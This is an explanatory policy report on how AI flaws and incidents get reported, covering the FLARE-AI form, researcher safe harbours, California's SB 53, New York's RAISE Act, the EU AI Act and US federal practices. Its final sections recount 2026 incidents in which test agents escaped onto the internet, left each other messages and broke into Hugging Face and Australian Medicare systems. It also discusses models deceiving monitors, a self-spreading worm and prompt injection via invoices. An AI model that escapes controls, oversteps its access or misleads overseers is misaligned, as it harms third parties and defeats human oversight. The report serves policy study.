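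FLARE-AI's third question addresses a gap in most of the existing forms. Possessing the material it asks about can be a crime, even if it is kept as evidence, and the AI Incident Database was the only one of the twelve whose form had guidance about this. If someone answers yes, FLARE-AI directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't let them submit the report in the usual way.

The forms also vary in length, from 7 fields to 53. Reporters wanted short forms, but recipients wanted detail. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through the company's website or another firm's product. Most forms collect the model's name but little else of this kind. Only Google and the CERT Coordination Center ask whether the reporter plans to make the problem public, which recipients need to know to decide what to handle first.

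As a compromise, FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all, many of which appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. Reporters can answer "unknown" if they can't identify the model. They also rate the harm to an individual separately from the harm to society. Academics had asked for separate ratings because a chatbot's flattery might do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions of conversations.

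Until May 2026, Anthropic (2026) instructed people in its vulnerability policy to send a separate report to every AI service affected by a flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI turns a reporter's answers into one machine-readable file, suggests recipients and lets the reporter choose among them. Reporters who would rather contact organisations themselves can download the file without sending it.

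When Zhu and colleagues released the tool in July 2026, it was still a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research, along with whether it improves coordination. In the trials so far, specialists mainly found confusing words and missing options, which the team then fixed. Most of the organisations consulted were North American or European, and none of the 49 people took part as an ordinary user.

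Making reports easier to send could also make the sorting problem worse. If someone reports an invented flaw to twelve recipients, twelve teams may waste time on it. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team about large numbers of near-identical reports and suggested software that compares the reports' meaning, not just their wording. The software would catch duplicates, but someone would still have to check whether the flaw was real.

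A US House bill would create a government programme with a similar purpose. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a voluntary reporting programme and support common definitions and a national database. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of the sponsors, describes the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities. It isn't clear from this whether a pharmacy customer could use it too.

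### The legal risk of looking for flaws

Outside researchers may also hesitate to report a flaw because finding it could get them into legal trouble. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, asking a chatbot a thousand medical questions to see whether it treats women's symptoms less seriously may not count as security research, though probing a server for a way in clearly does.

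The Justice Department's policy also can't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Losing the account is probably the more immediate worry for many researchers, because they can't test the model without one.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) called for legal protection as part of a wider plan for reporting AI flaws. The paper grew out of a 2024 workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants asked for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share the findings. FLARE-AI is an attempt to standardise the reports and improve how findings are shared. A company's disclosure programme would need a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith.

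An earlier proposal, AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, called for companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbour is harder to put into practice because a person testing whether a model will help make a weapon types much the same words as a person who wants the weapon. The company needs some way to tell them apart before its filters suspend the account.

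OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in response to a draft of the proposal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Cohere, another developer, allowed stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. Despite these partial exceptions, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged outside testing.

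In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard terms for AI research. Companies that adopt them promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. The announcement named no AI developer that had signed up. Companies must opt in to these terms, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research applies to new programmes by default.

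The terms cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A pharmacy that runs a chatbot on a rented model could therefore authorise tests of its own website, but probably not of the model. A researcher testing the chatbot might need permission from both the pharmacy and the model's provider.

Companies' existing promises to protect researchers cover security research better than research into how models behave. IBM (2025) protects good-faith research into security flaws. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over vulnerability research that follows its bounty rules, but those rules put jailbreaks and harmful answers out of scope, so a person who reports a jailbreak can't be sure the promise applies. Anthropic also keeps "sole determination" of whether someone acted in good faith. HackerOne advises against this and says the two sides should try to agree, then look to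 common standards if they can't. A safe harbour is much less useful to researchers if the company can decide after a dispute begins that it never applied.

### What users and deployers notice

Ordinary users may not know there is a problem to report, whereas a researcher who sets out to make a chatbot misbehave knows when it has worked. A parent who trusts a wrong dose from a chatbot, for example, may blame the illness or the medicine if the child gets sicker. But users also see things that testers are unlikely to see. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for months can describe how its flattery affected them.

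There seems to be no good estimate of how many users report the problems they notice, but many may not, for several reasons. Zhu and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what a user should do when something goes wrong. Anthropic lets users report safety problems simply by email, but the parent would first have to know that the pharmacy's assistant ran on Anthropic's model. The parent might also have to share a conversation about a sick child, with no payment and perhaps no reply. California law gives the public a way to report the most serious incidents to the state, but a single wrong dose would be unlikely to qualify.

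Rare errors are especially hard to spot from individual complaints. Suppose a model gets the unit wrong in one of every thousand answers about doses, and each pharmacy that uses it gives 50,000 such answers a month. Each pharmacy then gives 50 wrong answers a month. If one customer in ten notices, and one in ten of those complains, each pharmacy receives a complaint about once every two months and may well treat it as a fluke. Across 40 pharmacies there would be about 20 complaints a month, enough for someone to see a pattern, but only if the complaints reached the same place. In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed collecting and combining individual reports in this way. A complaint would then be useful even if its sender couldn't prove anything, whereas a bug bounty requires much more evidence.

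Deployers could pass users' reports to developers. The parent would only need to tell the pharmacy that the dose was wrong. The pharmacy knows which model and version it uses, what instructions it gave the chatbot and how customers reach it, which is much of what developers told the FLARE-AI team they needed. If it keeps logs, it can also find the conversation, remove the customer's name, repeat the question several times and send the results to the developer.

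The pharmacy can also protect its customers in the meantime. It could pass every question about doses to a pharmacist, or use ordinary software to check each number against an approved table before the customer sees it. Instructing the chatbot to be careful with units would be easier but less reliable, since the model might not follow the instruction every time. These measures would leave the model unfixed for the other 39 pharmacies, and the pharmacy may not know who they are. If the developer updates the model, the pharmacy will have to test everything again.

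Once the pharmacy has protected its own customers, it has little reason to tell anyone else. A report would take staff time and would put in writing that its chatbot had given parents bad medical advice.

### Models and agents that no developer watches

Deployers matter even more when they run open-weight models on their own machines, because the developer has no logs to check. Matias and Zhang (2026) address this problem in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build it into products and use it.

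The memo is about New York's RAISE Act, which identifies the most advanced models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang think this is a poor way to judge agents. A small model that can send payments may do more damage than a large one that only answers questions, so they would also consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They note that by early 2026 people had downloaded AI agent tools in large numbers, and about half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments. Most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

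Their most worrying example is an experiment at the University of Toronto, where researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm could change its strategy as it spread. The first people to notice such a worm would probably be the owners of the infected computers, who might not know that an AI model was involved.

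Matias and Zhang's point about who can observe incidents with open-weight models still holds, although the worm was only an experiment and they don't estimate how many such incidents go unreported. The CERT Coordination Center could take a report about the worm, and Hugging Face could put a warning on the model's download page, but neither could be sure of reaching the people who already had a copy.

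Investigators would also have to be careful about trusting an agent's account of what it did. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. A useful report would therefore need independent records of the agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and the messages it sent. A small business that downloaded an agent to do its bookkeeping may not have kept these records.

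Matias and Zhang call for standards for reporting and analysing incidents, services that make reporting easier, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest rules may be the hardest to apply to privately run agents. If the bookkeeping agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the business may be both the only party with the records and the one the customer would sue.

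## What must developers report to governments?

The business with the bookkeeping agent could probably keep the mistake to itself, since few laws require small firms to report what an AI system did. Lawmakers have focused on the companies that build the largest models and on the worst things those models might do. California has required these companies to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The European Union regulates the models and some of the products built on them, but has postponed the rules for products. The US government has asked developers to report much more than California requires, but no federal law requires them to comply.

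### The rules side by side

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ (1 followed by 26 zeros) computing operations to train. The fines for failing to report apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

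The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a model that someone has set up for a particular use. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the split arose because lawmakers first wrote rules for systems with a specific purpose, then added a section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets welfare benefits.

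| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | An anonymised annual summary | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
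| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New York State, which is setting up an oversight office | An annual report from that office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
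| EU AI Act, Article 73, for most systems from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incidents" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Nothing routinely | Set by each member state |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | Developers and some deployers, if they choose | "Control incidents" and near misses | None that binds | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Whatever the developer publishes | None |

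### How much harm California requires

Under SB 53, a developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
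- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" (tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count)

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.

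These rules can exclude serious incidents while covering less serious ones. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a leading model and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to tell California. But if an agent escapes its developer's control, takes over a warehouse robot and breaks a worker's finger, the developer must report it, because losing control of the model caused a bodily injury. If the same agent instead stole $900 million from a bank and injured no one, the loss would be below the law's $1 billion threshold. The developer would have to report the theft only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The law almost certainly doesn't cover the pharmacy chatbot whose wrong dose puts a child in hospital, since nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

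The injury requirement can also delay a warning, which would be most useful on the day of the theft. A developer may discover a theft of weights the day it happens, but an injury may follow months later in another country, and the developer may never hear about it. Until an injury occurs, the theft isn't a critical safety incident, so the 15-day reporting period doesn't start.

LawAI points out that only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, and that no developer can judge with confidence whether a deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If a model hides one file from a monitor, two honest engineers could easily disagree about whether it does, and a company that would rather not report can choose the engineer who thinks it doesn't.

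One argument for a high threshold is that outsiders can check whether someone was injured or killed, whereas "risk" is a matter of opinion. Another is that a small state office can read a few reports about disasters more carefully than a large number about minor oddities. But the physical-injury test fits computer crime badly, since a break-in can do enormous damage without injuring anyone. It also means that the state will hear about many dangerous failures only after someone has been hurt.

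California's government seems to accept at least part of this criticism. In Executive Order N-9-26, the governor tells a state agency to recommend amendments, including a new definition that covers loss of control over a model. LawAI proposes that developers report specific observable events whether or not harm follows, including unauthorised access to unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and a model getting around its developer's controls. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid the duty to report by not looking for incidents.

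LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to the company instead of the model. A frontier developer only has to report incidents that involve its frontier models, and the law encourages reports about its smaller ones. Training methods are getting more efficient, so a model below the 10²⁶ threshold may soon be able to do what the largest models do today. Outsiders also have trouble telling who the law covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. The true list may well have been longer, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use.

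### The 24-hour notice

SB 53 requires faster reporting in emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority. Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, this can be any police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The developer has to work out which one is suitable, which may be obvious for a poisoned water supply but less so for an AI agent copying itself between servers in several states.

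SB 53's 24-hour duty is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and most types of incident count only if someone has already been hurt. The duty would apply if a runaway agent had injured one person and might injure more. It probably wouldn't apply if the agent was about to injure its first victim, unless it had also deceived its developer. A sensible company would call the police in both cases.

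The notice isn't designed for reporting dangerous users either. If someone tells a chatbot about a plan to attack a school, the model may be working normally, and other rules and policies cover whether the company calls the police.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York gives developers much less time. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. An oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish a report each year. The attorney general can sue developers for failing to report or for making false statements.

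The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the time allowed. Suppose a developer's monitoring software flags something odd on 1 March, and engineers establish on 12 March that a model caused an injury. Under the wording of Hochul's announcement, the New York report is due on 15 March. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so its report is due on 16 March if discovery means the first alert, or 27 March if it means the engineers' finding. A company can delay every one of these deadlines by investigating slowly, except the 16 March one, which runs from the first alert.

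A large developer that operates in both states will probably meet New York's shorter deadline and send California the same facts. But New York's definition resembles California's, so the developer might not have to report the stolen weights or the $900 million theft to either state.

### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's trigger is a "serious incident", one that leads "directly or indirectly" to any of four results:

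- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One victim is enough to require a report. If a general-purpose model with systemic risk gave the wrong dose that put the child in hospital, its provider would have to tell the AI Office, provided it learned about the case and the link to its model.

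The definition fits break-ins less well. Lawmakers wrote it for systems and never adapted it to models, and LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Under that reading, the theft from the bank might not be a serious incident. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment, whether by an outsider or by the model itself.

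The Code of Practice has similar wording. Companies can sign this voluntary document to show how they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and most other large developers have done so, though Meta refused. It sets deadlines for a first report according to what happened:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

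After that, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. California doesn't require updates.

Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. The Commission's reading still matters a lot, because only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them. But a company that disagreed could argue that the Act itself doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. LawAI thinks a court should side with the Commission, because a rule meant to keep regulators informed of dangerous models would otherwise miss some of the most dangerous things they do. That seems right given the rule's purpose, but it's harder to predict whether judges would read the Act so broadly. The uncertainty may already affect what companies report. OpenAI reported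 one of its agent incidents of 2026 to the AI Office but not an earlier one.

The reporting duty is also weak for models that a company uses only internally, because the Act generally applies to models on the EU market. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development, but a developer could keep its strongest model for its own staff and claim that it never had to report. LawAI would extend the duty to any internal model whose actions have a substantial foreseeable effect in the EU. It also wants the AI Office to clarify whether developers must report near misses, and thinks they should when a near miss reveals that a model has become materially more dangerous.

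Article 73 works differently because it applies to finished products. The provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and always within 15 days. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. This last rule would help in the benefits example, in which a panel had to find out whether the chatbot had changed between two tests.

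Companies don't have to follow most of this yet. Article 73 depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, and the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments of 2026 postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 73 will require makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because they already report injuries under medical-device law.

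### What Washington asks for

In October 2026 the US government made two much broader requests. One came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so federal documents now use "SI". The task force announced that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

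The demand doesn't appear to create a legal duty, despite the word "must". Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority or budget. A president can direct federal agencies, but a company that doesn't report breaks no law unless Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, has required it to report. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October.

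The task force also builds on an accord that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed at the White House in September. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump has called the one-page document "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timeline.

Companies may still have good reasons to comply. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's four leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can demand documents under its own consumer-protection powers and is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that ignored the task force might worry about what the commission would do next. This pressure can work, but it is unpredictable. Nobody has defined "incident" or "immediately" for this purpose, so a company can't be sure when it has done enough.

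Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, has the job of designing a proper reporting system, meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In early November Hoefer still said only that Michael was in charge of designing it, and the task force doesn't seem to have published a form, a definition or a deadline since. The task force gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

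The other request is much more precise. The day after the meeting, NIST (the government's standards institute), the NSA (its electronic intelligence agency) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company notices any effect.

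If the bookkeeping agent's owner told it only to draft payments and it sent one anyway, that would be a control incident, provided the payment was significant. If the agent paid because hidden text in a fake invoice told it to, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would not be a control incident, although it might well be a cybersecurity incident. If the owner found that the agent had access to the bank password and removed that access in time, that would probably be a near miss. A wrong answer about a drug dose wouldn't be any of these.

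The distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions helps engineers, because an attack and an agent that oversteps by itself need different fixes. It may be less useful for deciding what to report on the first day, because the company might need weeks to find out whether hidden text influenced the agent, and the victim has lost the money in either case.

The agencies don't describe control incidents consistently. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described them as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. This would exclude an agent that only disabled a monitor inside a laboratory, which the joint document clearly includes. The NSA also "strongly" encouraged every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices, a much larger group than the practices' main audience.

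The last three practices cover telling affected parties, the government and the public. Hoefer notes that the document gives companies channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to all three agencies: NIST, NSA and CISA. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and work out the root cause. They recommend that companies give outsiders a way to report incidents to the company, which would help a victim who knows only that some agent broke in. Following all this would give the government far more information than SB 53 does. But Johnson (2026) emphasises in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the whole document is voluntary.

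A pending federal rule would require victims of cyberattacks to report them. The rule would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. Companies such as power suppliers would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule missed that September target and was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company would report what happened to its computers but might not know whose agent it was.

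### Deployers, the public and the police

SB 53 doesn't require deployers to report anything. This is a large gap, since they are often the first to learn of harm. The EU AI Act handles this better, at least on paper. A business that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. That would help when a provider has abandoned a system, but few deployers will know about the rule, and it also won't apply until the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

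Anyone in California can report an event to Cal OES, but the public's role is small. The reporting system asks for the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A member of the public would also struggle to explain why an event qualifies without knowing how much computing power went into the model. Employees are better placed to report, and SB 53 protects certain staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. State officials can pass employees' reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

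The police appear in these laws mainly as people to call in an emergency. In Europe they are also deployers, and some of the software they use counts as high-risk, so they will have to report serious incidents to the provider like other deployers. But the Act lets them withhold sensitive operational data, so a provider might learn that its software led to a wrongful arrest without getting the case details that would explain why.

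### What California should do with the reports

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence as well as deal with emergencies. Ziosi and colleagues say the state faces an "evidence dilemma", because lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. They propose a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. They regard how California sorts incident reports as one of a few early choices that will shape the state's handling of AI for years. They also want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the organisations that can evaluate models. Two of the report's co-authors now have a direct stake in the outcome, as one has moved to Cal OES and the other to Anthropic.

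The state's ability to verify incident reports looks weak. A developer has to supply only the four items on the Cal OES form, and it can choose whether to amend its report when it learns more. LawAI notes that nothing in SB 53 lets Cal OES order a technical investigation or a follow-up. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of how they have assessed the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but these cover only the assessments they chose to make, so a company that examines those risks less can report less.

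Suppose Cal OES receives three reports on the same morning. The first is about a runaway agent that injured someone last month and that the developer has since shut down. The second is about an agent still running on servers the developer can't reach. The third is about a model that hid its work from a monitor, using a trick that may well work on other companies' monitors. Cal OES should handle the second report first, and probably the third next, because other companies may be exposed now. But the form has no questions about whether the danger is continuing or who else might have the same weakness, so Cal OES would have to rely on the developer to mention these things.

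Cal OES can send reports to the governor, the legislature, appropriate state agencies and the federal government, but the law gives it no power to share them with other developers, so it couldn't warn those companies directly. LawAI recommends letting Cal OES confidentially alert companies with the same vulnerability, demand records, question people and examine the systems. These powers would improve safety more than a longer reporting form would, but Cal OES would need experts to use them well.

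It would need them even more if lawmakers widened the definition. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. If developers had reported 1,000 escapes over three months, Cal OES would have received about 11 reports a day. It could manage that by asking for a full report within days only when an agent reached someone else's systems or the danger was continuing. For the rest, it could ask for a monthly count, which would still show a trend and take much less work to produce and read.

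The public will see very little of this. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In the summary, Cal OES must combine and anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law covers so few developers that readers could probably guess which company an interesting detail came from, so Cal OES may have to remove such details. If that left only a count of incidents, the summary would be poor evidence for future laws.

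### Should federal law override the states?

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft legislation that would override them. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, because that takes a court or Congress. Congress has so far been reluctant to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

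The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, a bill introduced in the House, would temporarily stop states from enforcing many of their laws on AI models. Another bill before the current Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal duty for developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

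Supporters of a federal override of state reporting laws have good arguments for a single federal system. They argue that developers release the same model in every state, so fifty definitions of an incident would require fifty legal reviews without improving safety. They also argue that during an emergency, the engineers who understand the problem would spend their time filling in forms. Federal agencies have classified information and technical staff that a state emergency office lacks, and they can warn the whole country at once.

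They are weaker arguments for cancelling the state laws now. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are similar enough that one well-written report could probably satisfy both, and there is no equivalent federal duty to replace them. An override today would replace a narrow obligation with a voluntary document and a task force's warning. States can also test rules before Congress adopts them. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience can give Congress evidence about what works. Congress would lose that evidence if it overrode the law before the first annual summary came out. Federal agencies are still working out the basics. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

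SB 53 already contains a compromise that lets developers follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of California's. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. The federal text doesn't have to be mandatory or require reports to California, so the three agencies' voluntary practices could qualify if they were strict enough. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard would violate California law if it then failed to meet that standard.

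## Who was told about the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Lawmakers got an early test of these rules between July and October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were training or testing had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission or used public websites in ways nobody intended. Very little of this news came through official reporting channels. Hugging Face found an intruder on its own servers. An Australian agency received an email at an inbox for public security tips, and police in Philadelphia learned in October that a July tip about an unsolved murder had come from an AI model.

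### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Agents in the test got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the answers. The main breach lasted from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the breach without help from OpenAI. The public first heard of it on 16 July from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that it didn't know which model was involved. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement.

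Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

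OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. According to its August technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They told JFrog, which makes the software, about the weakness on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

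OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the July response hadn't known about the agents' message board or understood its significance. The company had a routine for telling a software maker about a flaw and used it within a day, but what its staff had seen in May didn't reach the people who needed it in July. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Halting the test on 27 June would have stopped it two weeks before the break-in.

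On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, but neither company realised that their incidents were connected. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face again, it had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July and mentioned it, the companies might have made the connection three days sooner.

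On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models were responsible for the breach. A week later it added that agents had used accounts on four services during the breach, and a few more in other tests, and that it was telling the services' owners directly. The August report also disclosed that agents had used Hugging Face accounts without authorisation in May, in work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the breach.

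OpenAI notified EU authorities, but California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief. Their judgement fits the wording of SB 53, since nobody was hurt. EU rules didn't require an independent investigation either, but OpenAI arranged one. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their findings on the agents' behaviour the same day as OpenAI's report.

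After the attack, OpenAI stopped training the model that had driven most of it, locked away the model's files, and began centralising incident response. It also gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets security teams use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face, which had been attacked over a weekend, improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

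### The Australian government websites

After the breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found that agents had entered Australian government websites in June. One agent had to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When it couldn't find the figure, it broke into Services Australia's statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took files that weren't public.

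The breach is unusually well documented because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets the messages out by date. The agent broke in on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but OpenAI did not tell the agency for about four more weeks.

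At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a report of the breach to an address that Services Australia uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff discovered the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They started testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

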